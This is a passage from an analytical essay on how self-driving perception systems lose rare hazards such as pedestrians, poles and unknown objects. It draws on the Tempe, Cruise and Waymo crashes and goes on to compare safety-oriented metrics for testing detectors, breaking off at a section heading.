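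That limit leaves room for a staged response, since a car could brake lightly at 2 m/s² for the steel plate and still pass. But neither test resembles a plastic bag, a shadow or a pedestrian who stops at the edge of the lane, so a car could pass both and still brake needlessly every day. Although the standard tests for misses in the dark, it doesn't test for false alarms there.

When NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, it also discussed two alternatives to track tests: process documentation from manufacturers and a requirement for cars to store data. It included neither in the false-activation requirement it adopted. Stored data would probably have been more useful than either track test, because it could have shown how often cars brake for nothing on real roads.

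By April, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had already left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the latest delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). When NHTSA announced the proposal, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the extra time would ensure that the systems were reliable and that drivers trusted them. This is the same disagreement about c and C, and the announcement gives no figure for either.

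### Why tuning drifts towards suppression

Engineers who adjust a system from experience will tend to make it brake less and less, even if nobody intends to trade safety for comfort. This is because false alarms are frequent and everyone in the car feels them, while misses are rare and many go undetected.

Suppose an engineer changes a setting so that the software ignores half of all false alarms but also one real hazard in ten. If only one of the next 1,000 triggers is real, needless stops fall from 999 to about 500. There is a 90 percent chance that the software still catches the real hazard, in which case the test results show only improvement.

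If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the change is worthwhile, because it avoids the harm of 500 needless stops and adds expected harm equal to 50. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the same test results mean that the change does more harm than good, because the added expected harm equals 1,000 needless stops.

Each repetition of the change removes fewer false alarms, because fewer are left. Even at a ratio of 500, the fifth such change does slightly more harm than good, and by then the software ignores 41 percent of real hazards. The engineers would still see needless stops fall by half each time.

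Before the crash, ATG's records listed 25 cases of another vehicle hitting one of its cars from behind, any of which could have been blamed on needless braking, but no collision with a pedestrian. The bollard strike was the closest thing to a warning about unusual objects partly in the car's lane. ATG also counted harsh braking as a "bad experience" for passengers, but the software's failure to predict a pedestrian would not have given them one unless the car nearly hit her.

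Operators could reveal some misses by taking control. After each takeover, the tablet in ATG's cars showed two icons for ten seconds, and the operator could mark the event as potentially hazardous or as merely odd behaviour by the software. This worked only if the operator noticed the danger. If the software wrongly predicted that someone would stay out of the lane, and the person then happened to stop at the kerb, the operator had nothing to report.

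### Rare hazards and human drivers

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often the rarer it is. The effect is well established in searches for weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images. These studies do not show how driving software behaves, because software does not become less likely to report a hazard after an hour without one. But people set the software's thresholds, and they too learn from experience in which real hazards are rare.

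*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested the effect with licensed drivers aged 20 to 35. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched third-of-a-second dashboard camera clips and pressed a key to report whether there was a hazard that required a response. They then saw whether they were right. Each participant completed one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which only 4 percent did.

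| | Hazard in 50% of clips | Hazard in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms on safe clips | 8.6% | 1.4% |

Participants could distinguish hazards from safe scenes about equally well in both sessions, but they had raised their threshold, so they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard.

The higher threshold was sensible for the task participants were given. In 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, it means about nine more misses but 69 fewer false alarms, so participants were right more often. It is worse overall only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true on the road, but the feedback in the task treated both errors alike.

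The effect grew when hazards became even rarer. In another experiment, with 32 participants, misses rose from 36.6 percent when one in 10 clips contained a hazard to 56.9 percent when one in 100 did. Each participant saw only five hazards in the rarer condition, so these figures are less precise. Half the participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference.

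Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same responses using danger ratings from 48 other drivers. In the first experiment, participants missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. But the title somewhat overstates the evidence, because the effect for that quarter was not statistically significant in the other experiments after correction for multiple comparisons. It was half as large when participants could correct a wrong key press, so some of the misses may have been accidental key presses.

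*Safety in numbers*, a driving-simulator study by Beanland, Lenne and Underwood, comes closer to real driving. Participants had to report every bus and motorcycle they saw, and they were slower to detect whichever was rare.

Feedback strongly affected the results. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling participants after each clip whether they were right, misses rose only from 23.6 to 26.6 percent when hazards were rare, which was not a significant difference. When the screen reported only missed hazards, misses rose from 16.1 to 25.6 percent, less than half the increase in the first experiment. Real driving mostly provides the opposite kind of feedback. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that drivers often find they "did not need to brake", and each time this happens, they may become a little less ready to respond to the next hazard.

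## Where do detectors, trackers and training data lose rare hazards?

A perception system can lose a rare hazard at almost every step between the sensors and the planner, because each step discards some of its input. Most of these steps exist to remove false alarms, and engineers tune them on ordinary traffic. Rare objects tend to score lower, appear less steadily and fit the available labels less well, so the same settings discard more of them. The table lists the main steps and whether the published record of the Tempe crash shows a loss at each.

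| Step | How it can lose a rare hazard | Seen in Tempe? |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Deletes weak detections | No sign of it |
| Merging of boxes | Keeps one of several overlapping boxes | Not published |
| Radar filter | Ignores objects that seem stationary | No, radar detected Herzberg first |
| Handover between sensors | Starts a new object without the old one's speed | Yes |
| Tracker's confirmation rule | Waits for several sightings | Not published |
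| Closed list of classes | Forces a wrong label, or none | Partly: "other" was available, but the software treated it as stationary |
| Unstable label | Changes the forecast at each switch | Yes |
| Reset of history | Discards past positions at each new label | Yes |
| Training data | Contains too few examples, or has lost them to cleaning | Not published |

### Thresholds, merged boxes and filters

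A detector proposes boxes around possible objects, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. If it has trained on a million cars and a few hundred wheelchairs, it will usually score a wheelchair lower, so a threshold that suits cars removes a larger share of wheelchairs. The tracker never receives the deleted boxes. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets nothing from an object that scores 0.45 in ten consecutive frames, even though those ten boxes may be better evidence than a single box that scores 0.6.

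Detectors often propose several boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if the result exceeds a limit, it keeps only the box with the higher score. Seen from above, a bicycle and the person pushing it might fill a box of 1.8 by 0.9 metres, with the person alone in a box of 0.9 by 0.9 metres inside it, which gives an overlap of 0.5. If the limit is 0.4 and "bicycle" scores 0.55 against 0.52 for "pedestrian", the pedestrian box is removed, and the planner receives no information that the scores were close. In the next scan, "pedestrian" may score higher and the bicycle box would be removed instead. Some systems remove duplicates only within the same class, which would keep both boxes but report two objects in the same place.

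Other filters compare one sensor with another. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that deletes a lidar detection unless a camera-based detector has found something nearby. It works well on average. On the rarest classes in the paper's comparison, a lidar-only detector has an average precision (a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false reports) of 4.3, and a system with this filter has 9.4. But the filter also deletes real objects that only the lidar can detect. If the Volvo's cameras captured no more than its forward video suggests, this filter would have deleted the detections of Herzberg for the first 3 seconds after the lidar picked her up. ATG's software evidently had no such filter, because it labelled her from lidar data throughout.

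Radar has a different weakness. It measures how fast an object is approaching, but a stopped lorry, a drain cover and an overhead sign all approach a moving car at the same speed. Many radars measure height too poorly to tell them apart, so driver-assistance software has often ignored stationary objects. *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024) summarises two Tesla crashes from 2016 in which discounting radar detections may have played a part. In Florida, a car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road, and Tesla said that the radar had filtered the lorry out as an overhead sign to prevent false braking. In China, a car hit a street sweeper that its camera had not recognised, and its software acted only when camera and radar agreed.

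A person crossing the road can also look stationary to radar, because she moves almost entirely sideways. With the positions assumed in the earlier worked example, Herzberg was 107 metres ahead of the Volvo and about 9 metres to its left when the radar detected her. She was moving at 1.7 metres per second, but only about 0.15 metres per second of that was towards the car. A filter that ignored anything moving towards the car at less than walking pace would have removed her, but ATG's radar reported her.

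### A tracker's confirmation rule

A tracker needs a rule for when a series of detections counts as an object. It typically opens a tentative track at the first detection, confirms the track after several more, and deletes it after several misses. The planner receives only confirmed tracks.

Suppose the sensors scan ten times a second, and the tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row and deletes it after three misses in a row. If the detector reports the object in a share p of scans, confirmation takes on average (1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³) scans. For p = 0.5, that is 0.875 / 0.0625 = 14 scans, or 1.4 seconds. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula gives the average number of scans before the tracker deletes a confirmed object.

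| Scans in which the detector reports the object | Average time to confirm | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Average time before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 seconds | 7 metres | 111 seconds |
| 70% | 0.6 seconds | 13 metres | 5.1 seconds |
| 50% | 1.4 seconds | 28 metres | 1.4 seconds |
| 40% | 2.4 seconds | 49 metres | 0.9 seconds |

This rule barely affects a car that the detector reports in nine scans out of ten. But an unusual object that the detector reports in only four scans out of ten stays hidden from the planner for 2.4 seconds on average, then is visible for less than a second before the tracker deletes it and starts again.

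The rule is popular because it removes noise well. If random noise causes a false detection at one spot in 5 percent of scans, there are about 1,800 false detections there an hour, but three in a row occur only about four times an hour.

A looser rule would confirm an object after three detections in any five scans. An object detected in 40 percent of scans would then have a 32 percent chance of being confirmed within the first half-second, up from 14 percent. But the chance of confirming the noise in any given half-second would roughly triple, from 0.04 to 0.12 percent. These figures treat each scan as independent, which is optimistic for the rare object. A detector that misses an object because of its shape will probably miss it again in the next scan.

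Many trackers also ignore detections with low scores, and others use them only to extend an existing track. The second approach helps a tracker follow a person who walks behind a parked car and comes out again, but not an object that has never scored highly enough to start a track.

The NTSB did not publish a confirmation rule for ATG's software, but the software erased Herzberg's tracking history each time it relabeled her, which had much the same effect on the forecast of her path as repeatedly deleting her track.

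### A pedestrian lost to tracking

Trackers can also lose someone they have followed for a long time. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using two partly redacted reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for 35 seconds when a human driver in the next lane struck her. The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds later. Within a second of the first collision, its software dropped its track of her. After that it detected and classified her only intermittently, and it last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

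She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph and could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 5.2 m/s², if the brakes had responded without delay. The technical report found that immediate braking would have avoided the collision. Instead the car sped up slightly, sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

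The software issued that command because it had found that the road directly ahead was occupied, and it was designed to assume that whatever was there might be a vulnerable road user. This fallback did not depend on a track of the pedestrian, a label or a movement history, so it still worked after the tracker had failed, but by then it was too late to prevent the collision.

The car stopped with the pedestrian underneath it. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

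Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replies that it was inappropriate for the car to "forget" someone whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. Tracking a person whom a car has thrown sideways is hard, but the software only needed to record that she was probably still nearby, not her exact position, and wait for a remote operator before moving the car.

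Waiting also causes problems, because a car that stops for every pedestrian it loses sight of will often block the road for someone who has walked away. Cruise had already drawn criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

### When an object fits no class

Most classifiers choose from a closed list of classes, and the formula usually used to convert their raw scores into percentages hides how poor the best match is. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these values, so only the differences between scores affect the result. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian become 67, 24 and 9 percent. If an object resembles nothing on the list and scores −8, −9 and −10, the percentages are the same. Software that receives only the percentages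 therefore cannot distinguish a probable vehicle from an object unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

A wrong label can also make a system miss the object altogether. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair standing in the road that a conventional lidar model labels as road surface. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) found similar errors when they placed unexpected objects on real roads. Models tended to give the objects familiar labels with high confidence.

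ATG researchers published a method for identifying unknown objects a month before the NTSB adopted its final report on the Tempe crash. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of a driver who sees a small dark animal ahead and changes lanes without knowing what it is. The network learns which lidar points belong together, whatever the object. It first assigns points to known objects, then groups the remaining points into unknown objects.

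The method found 66.5 percent of 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses, and 71.3 percent of the unknown objects in a larger set of ordinary drives. Wong and colleagues did not measure precision because their annotators had not marked everything the method might reasonably report, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. They left the use of motion to identify objects for future work.

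The lidar model mistook the armchair for background, but the test car's software did not make this mistake with Herzberg because it already had a label for unknown objects.

### Too few examples, and too much cleaning

Detectors are much worse at classes that are rare in their training data. Yang and colleagues, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, measured the gap on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban driving scenes. A detector that used only lidar had an average precision of 76.4 on the common classes and 3.5 on the rarest. Their system, which adds cameras and models trained on images from the internet, scored 79.9 on the common classes and 27.6 on the rarest. The table compares this system with an earlier one that also combined lidar and cameras. Raquel Urtasun, who also worked on ATG's 2019 method, co-wrote the paper.

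| Class | Earlier system | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Adult | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Bicycle | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Child | 8.8 | 29.8 |
| Stroller | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Things people push or pull | 58.1 | 50.0 |

A detector can score this poorly on children even if it detects most of them, because a child labelled as an adult counts as a miss for one class and a false detection for the other. Yang and colleagues show an example of this error. Mislabelling a child matters much less for braking than missing the child completely, although it could still make a forecast of the child's movement wrong if children move differently from adults. The score for things people push or pull shows that a system can improve on rare classes overall while getting worse at one of them.

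Some examples of rare objects also contain little information. A distant bicycle, for instance, may reflect only a few laser pulses. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts how often training repeats a scan according to both how rare its objects are and how much of their shape the lidar captured. In one experiment, this raised the average precision for bicycles from 30.6 to 35.9 and the average over all classes from 55.2 to 56.3.

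Repeating scans does not add new kinds of object. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead generates matching camera and lidar data for artificial examples of rare classes, and discards examples that fail checks of meaning and geometry. This improved detection of rare classes on two datasets, but the developer still has to choose which classes to generate. *SemLT3D* (2026) lists children, strollers and emergency vehicles as rare and important. These are easy to think of in advance, but a person pushing a bicycle loaded with bags is harder to anticipate.

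Cleaning the training data can make the shortage of rare examples worse. One way to find labelling errors is to flag examples where a trained model strongly disagrees with the human label, but models also tend to disagree with correct labels on unusual objects. Suppose 10,000 examples have the label "pedestrian", of which 100 are wrong and 20 are people pushing bicycles. An automatic check removes 90 of the wrong labels and 15 of the people pushing bicycles. The error rate falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, but only five of the 20 people pushing bicycles remain. A human reviewer could keep the other 15 by checking the 105 flagged examples.

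Leaving unusual objects unlabelled also does harm, because training usually treats anything without a label as background. If mattresses appear in the data unlabelled, the detector learns to ignore them. Wong and colleagues noted this risk even for detectors meant to find objects of any class. Nekrasov and colleagues report that datasets often put unusual objects in a group such as "other object" and exclude that group from their benchmarks because its contents vary so much.

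### How well do systems find unknown objects?

Lidar systems have become much better at finding unknown objects since early 2025, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. The main evidence comes from the STU benchmark, which Nekrasov and colleagues created by driving past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports that only 87,499 of the 193,879,969 lidar points in the benchmark's validation set belong to unexpected objects, or about 45 in a scan of 99,000.

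When Li and colleagues set their method to catch 95 percent of the points on unexpected objects, it also flagged 1.43 percent of ordinary points. In each scan, it wrongly flagged about 1,400 points and correctly flagged 42 or 43. A newer method, in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026), reduced the share of ordinary points flagged to 0.08 percent, or about 80 per scan.

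Results for whole objects show the same pattern. On the benchmark's hidden test set, a simple older method that flags points with weak class scores found 26.1 percent of the unexpected objects, and the method of Li and colleagues found 25.6 percent, so both missed about three-quarters. The newer method raised far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply about 1.5 false reports for every correct one, compared with roughly 90 for the older method.

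The newest results are better still, but they come from the validation set, which is easier or at least more familiar to developers. Li and colleagues found half of the objects there, twice the share they found on the hidden test set. On the validation set, *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* reports 1,531 correct detections and 331 false ones over 1,960 scans, or about one false object every six scans. At that rate, a lidar that scans ten times a second would report between one and two false objects every second. A car could not brake for all of them. It would need something like the tracker's confirmation rule to remove them, and that rule takes longest to confirm rare objects.

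These scores also cover only objects within 50 metres, which a car at 45 mph travels in 2.5 seconds. Nekrasov and colleagues exclude objects with too few lidar points. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) criticise the benchmark for its simple scenes and build three harder datasets by inserting artificial objects into real scans from other lidars.

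### A pole that was detected but underrated

Software can also detect an object and then underestimate how much it matters. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. According to The Robot Report, the car was travelling at 8 mph and the poles stood level with the road instead of on a kerb.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions held at once. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard road edge on the car's map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole "a low damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

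The recall report does not define a damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to drive over a leaf but stop for a brick. In Phoenix the estimate was badly wrong for a pole. Poles are common, but they rarely stand on the drivable surface, and the map normally kept cars away from them.

This Waymo crash fits The Information's 2018 account of Uber's software better than the Tempe crash does, because Waymo's software apparently did treat an object in its path as not a problem.

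Waymo changed the software and the map, and had updated all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. Either change might have prevented the crash in Phoenix. The map change helps only where Waymo has marked the edge properly, while the software change could also help with a pole missing from the map.

### Remedies and their false alarms

A car could avoid many of these losses by treating anything that rises above the road as an obstacle, whatever its class. To do this, the software must first separate the road from the things on it. Nekrasov and colleagues found that methods for removing the ground depend heavily on their settings and miss many small objects. More sensitive settings would detect more of these objects, but would also cause the software to classify bumps and spray as obstacles.

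Adding a class for everything unknown can make a model worse at recognising known classes. Li and colleagues report that training a model to recognise unknown objects from the leftover points in ordinary datasets cut its score on known classes from 52.7 to 27.0. The leftover points came mostly from bins, parking meters and lamps, which are poor examples of unexpected objects. Li and colleagues had more success by raising random patches of road in the training scans into irregular lumps, which kept their model's score on known classes at 52.4.

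Another remedy is to keep the probability of every class instead of choosing one label. Suppose the software gives an object a 60 percent chance of being a vehicle, 30 percent of being a bicycle and 10 percent of being a pedestrian. With a single label, it predicts only that a vehicle will follow its lane. If it keeps all three, and a pedestrian in that position would walk into the car's path half the time, the risk of a conflict is at least 5 percent. That is far above the 0.2 percent threshold for braking in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 500. Without a single label to change, ATG's software also would not have needed to reset Herzberg's history.

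This calculation works only if small probabilities are accurate. If the software gives every parked car a 1 percent chance of being a pedestrian, the risk comes out at 0.5 percent, and the car slows down for all of them. Percentages that must add up to 100 are also unreliable for unknown objects, as the example with negative scores showed. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (Mohan, Hindel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a network that estimates the evidence for each class, so the total can be low when none fits. Mosco and colleagues compare each lidar point with a typical example of every known class and flag points that are far from all of them.

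Occupancy maps divide the space around the car into cells and mark each as free or occupied, without identifying objects. A person with a bicycle therefore fills the same cells however the classifier labels her. Cruise's fallback shows the value of this idea and its main weakness, which is that a map of the present moment does not show what is about to move into the lane. In Tempe, Herzberg did not start to enter the Volvo's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. A map that also estimated the speed of each occupied cell could have given an earlier warning. But exhaust and blowing leaves fill cells too, so the car would still need a way to decide which occupied cells it can drive through.

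Vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images, can recognise objects that are rare in driving data. Yang and colleagues used one trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. When they replaced it with a detector trained only on driving images, average precision on the rarest classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2. The vision-language model also introduced errors. In one scene it correctly detected a child but also detected a traffic cone that was not there, and the rest of the system had to use other data to reject the cone. The full system is too slow to run in real time, so Yang and colleagues consider it better suited for now to labelling recorded data, where it could help find the rare examples that training lacks.

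An independent braking system provides a backup when the main system fails. In draft testimony to the US Senate in November 2019, the NTSB described Volvo's automatic braking, which ATG had switched off, as "a layer of safety redundancy". If two systems each miss 10 percent of hazards and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. In practice the benefit is smaller, because darkness or an unusual shape may cause both to miss the same hazard. Their false alarms also add up. If each system brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles, the car will do so about twice in that distance.

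Shoker and colleagues argue that many earlier designs with a separate safety channel are too cautious, because the channel takes over whenever the main software is late with an answer. In their proposed design, a supervisor sets a deadline and accepts a rougher answer if time is short. For example, the software would only have to identify an elephant as an obstacle in time to brake. They had not yet tested the design when they published it.

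The full log of the Tempe crash does not support its use as an example of software that took too long to decide. ATG's software had a label and a forecast for Herzberg within half a second of first detecting her and updated them repeatedly, so a deadline for producing an answer would probably not have triggered a safety channel. A channel that checked the lidar positions itself could have calculated that she was walking towards the Volvo's lane.

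## How should a vehicle's perception be tested for rare hazards?

A perception test for rare hazards should measure whether the software recognises a conflict while the car can still avoid it. It should also report results for unusual hazards separately, because averaging them with ordinary traffic can hide failures. The most commonly published scores do neither, and ATG's software could have done well on some of them in Tempe.

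### One encounter, five results

The NTSB's log of the last 5.6 seconds gives very different results depending on what the test counts as success.

| What the test scores | Result in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Detects an object where Herzberg is | Yes, for all 5.6 seconds |
| Labels her a pedestrian | Never |
| Labels her a pedestrian or a bicycle | For 2.3 seconds (41 percent of the time) |
| Predicts that she will cross the road | Never |
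| Recognises the conflict in time to stop | No, about one second too late |

A company that scored only detection would have given the software a perfect score for an encounter in which the car killed someone. The last of these measures is the most useful because it has a deadline, the latest moment at which the car could still stop. That deadline depends on the car's speed and brakes, so a perception test needs to include them.

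A Waymo recall in May 2026 involved a similar gap between detecting a hazard and responding to it, which a test that scored only detection would have missed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

### What average precision hides

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it for pedestrians, they sort everything the detector labelled "pedestrian" by its score and work down the list. At each step they note the precision and recall so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, write it as:

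AP = ∫ P(R) dR, with R running from 0 to 1

Averaging AP over all classes gives mAP.

Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector makes five reports, which from highest score to lowest are correct, correct, false, correct and false. The detector finds the first two pedestrians at a precision of 1 and the third at a precision of 3/4, and it never finds the fourth. The average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

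Suppose a test set has ten classes and 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom are pushing bicycles. A detector that misses all 20 loses at most 0.2 points of average precision (AP) for pedestrians and 0.02 points of mAP, the mean AP over all ten classes. Raising the AP for traffic cones by one point would add 0.1 points of mAP, five times that loss. People pushing bicycles usually have no class of their own, so they don't get the equal weight that averaging over classes gives a rare class such as strollers.

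mAP also ignores where an object is. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports a phantom object directly in front of the car scores about the same as one that reports it 30 metres behind. And because mAP treats each frame separately, ten wrong labels for one person count the same as one wrong label for each of ten people. The second detector might recover from each error within a tenth of a second, while the first might never recognise the person at all.

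### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed judging a detector by how much its errors change what the car would do. They trained a planner, a neural network that predicts where the car will go next, on recorded drives. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and each time it gives every possible future position a probability. Their metric, PKL, adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at each moment over the next few seconds:

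PKL = Σ D, where D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability of a position given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. If the detector makes no errors, PKL is zero.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner assigns probabilities to only two positions. Given the true objects, it gives a 90 percent chance of the car stopping and a 10 percent chance of it driving on. If the detector misses a person in the lane and the two probabilities swap, D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If it instead misses a car in a nearby car park and the plan stays the same, D is zero, although the two misses would count equally in mAP.

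Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and orientation. They chose 75 scenes in which the two metrics disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People recruited online agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses. This gives PKL some support, but comments showed that some respondents had not understood the task, and their opinions are only indirect evidence about crashes.

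PKL would probably not have revealed the fault in Tempe. The planner's input is three map layers and five snapshots of the objects' outlines over two seconds, without their labels. If ATG's software had put Herzberg's outline in the right place, both runs would have been identical and PKL would have been zero, however often her label changed. The planner's map also extends only 60 metres ahead, or about three seconds of driving at 45 mph.

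A company could instead use its own prediction and planning software, and count a wrong label as an error whenever it changed the car's plan. But faults in that software would then affect the results. ATG's software had no goal for pedestrians crossing midblock. If it would have kept the car at the same speed even with Herzberg labelled correctly, the test would have counted her wrong labels as harmless.

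*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) acknowledges that all such metrics depend on the planner. It advises developers to verify the planner thoroughly first, and to compare only scores from the same planner. This dependence makes planner-based metrics hard to use for ranking detectors from different companies, but it matters less to a company testing a new version of its own car.

### Scoring errors by position

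Other metrics need no planner, because they penalise the errors of position most likely to cause a collision. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe a score called USC, for "uncompromising spatial constraints", which penalises a detector for reporting an object as smaller or farther away than it is. USC multiplies two ratios:

- the share of the object's true outline, from the car's viewpoint, that the reported box covers
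- the true distance divided by the reported distance, capped at 1 and averaged over three points on the object's near side.

A box that covers 80 percent of the outline of a lorry 20 metres away scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it places the lorry at 25 metres. It scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it places the lorry at 16 metres, because braking too early is safer than braking too late.

Liao and colleagues average the mean USC with NDS to form a combined score, NDS-USC. In a 2024 study, they had checked these scores against collision rates in simulated driving.

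| Score | Strength of correlation with simulated collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.81 |
| Mean USC | 0.81 |
| NDS-USC | 0.93 |

Squaring these figures shows that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and NDS-USC for 86 percent. But USC applies only to objects that the detector has found and matched to a real one, so if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, only the NDS part of the combined score falls.

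Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model to give more weight to the near side of objects. Its collision rate on the nuScenes recordings fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. Its NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so an engineer choosing by NDS would have picked the version with more collisions.

Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, change what counts as a correct detection. Their planning-aware precision (P-mAP) leaves out hidden objects and rejects any detection whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 metres farther away than the real one. To test it, they took the true positions of objects in a driving simulation, shifted some of them 0.6 metres towards or away from the car, and scored the car's driving from 0 to 1.

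| Change to reported positions | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 metres, moved closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 metres, moved away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 metres, moved closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 metres, moved away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, mAP is almost the same whichever way their perceived positions are shifted, but the car drives noticeably worse when they seem farther away than they are. P-mAP reflects this difference. Shifting distant objects farther away lowers P-mAP just as much as shifting nearby ones, yet it hardly affects the driving. Tanaka and colleagues' figures therefore only weakly support their conclusion that P-mAP also fits the results for distant objects.

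The choice of metric can change which detector ranks higher. In tests by Tanaka and colleagues, BEVFusion scored higher than CenterPoint on mAP (68.4 to 56.3) but lower on P-mAP (26.0 to 36.9).

### Scoring errors by speed and severity

Some safety scores also estimate how much harm a missed object could cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in 2020 and posted online five years later, describes an early example. The metric predicts which objects will come too close to the car and estimates the speed of a possible collision with any the system missed. It then multiplies the whole score by a factor for the worst case, from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death.

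In one example, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall 56 percent. One of the objects it misses is a cyclist in the car's path, so its safety score is 0.

Volk and colleagues open their paper with the Tempe crash, but their metric might not have flagged the software's failure. Its collision factor applies only to objects the system has not perceived, and ATG's software had detected Herzberg. The metric also lowers its tracking score when a tracker confuses one object with another, but that penalty is much milder.

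Gamerdinger and colleagues later developed a simpler score, which weights each missed object by its criticality (how soon it could be involved in a collision) multiplied by the severity of that collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real crashes. The risk of death at impact speed V for someone aged A is:

1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

With V in kilometres per hour, this formula gives Herzberg, who was 49, a 31 percent risk of death at 39 mph and a 2 percent risk at 23 mph. A companion formula gives her a 97 percent risk of death or serious injury at 39 mph, which converts to a severity of 0.78 out of 1.

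In one simulated scene, a detector misses a car approaching a junction from the left. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 as the two cars converge, while the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

The score's weakness is its test for whether a pedestrian is critical. Pedestrians count as critical if the car is within the distance they would walk in four seconds at their current speed, no matter how far the car would travel in that time. For Herzberg, walking at 1.7 metres per second, that distance would have been 6.8 metres, which the Volvo covered in about a third of a second. If nothing beyond that distance counts, a detector could miss her until it was far too late to brake and still score almost as well.

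### Scoring the forecast

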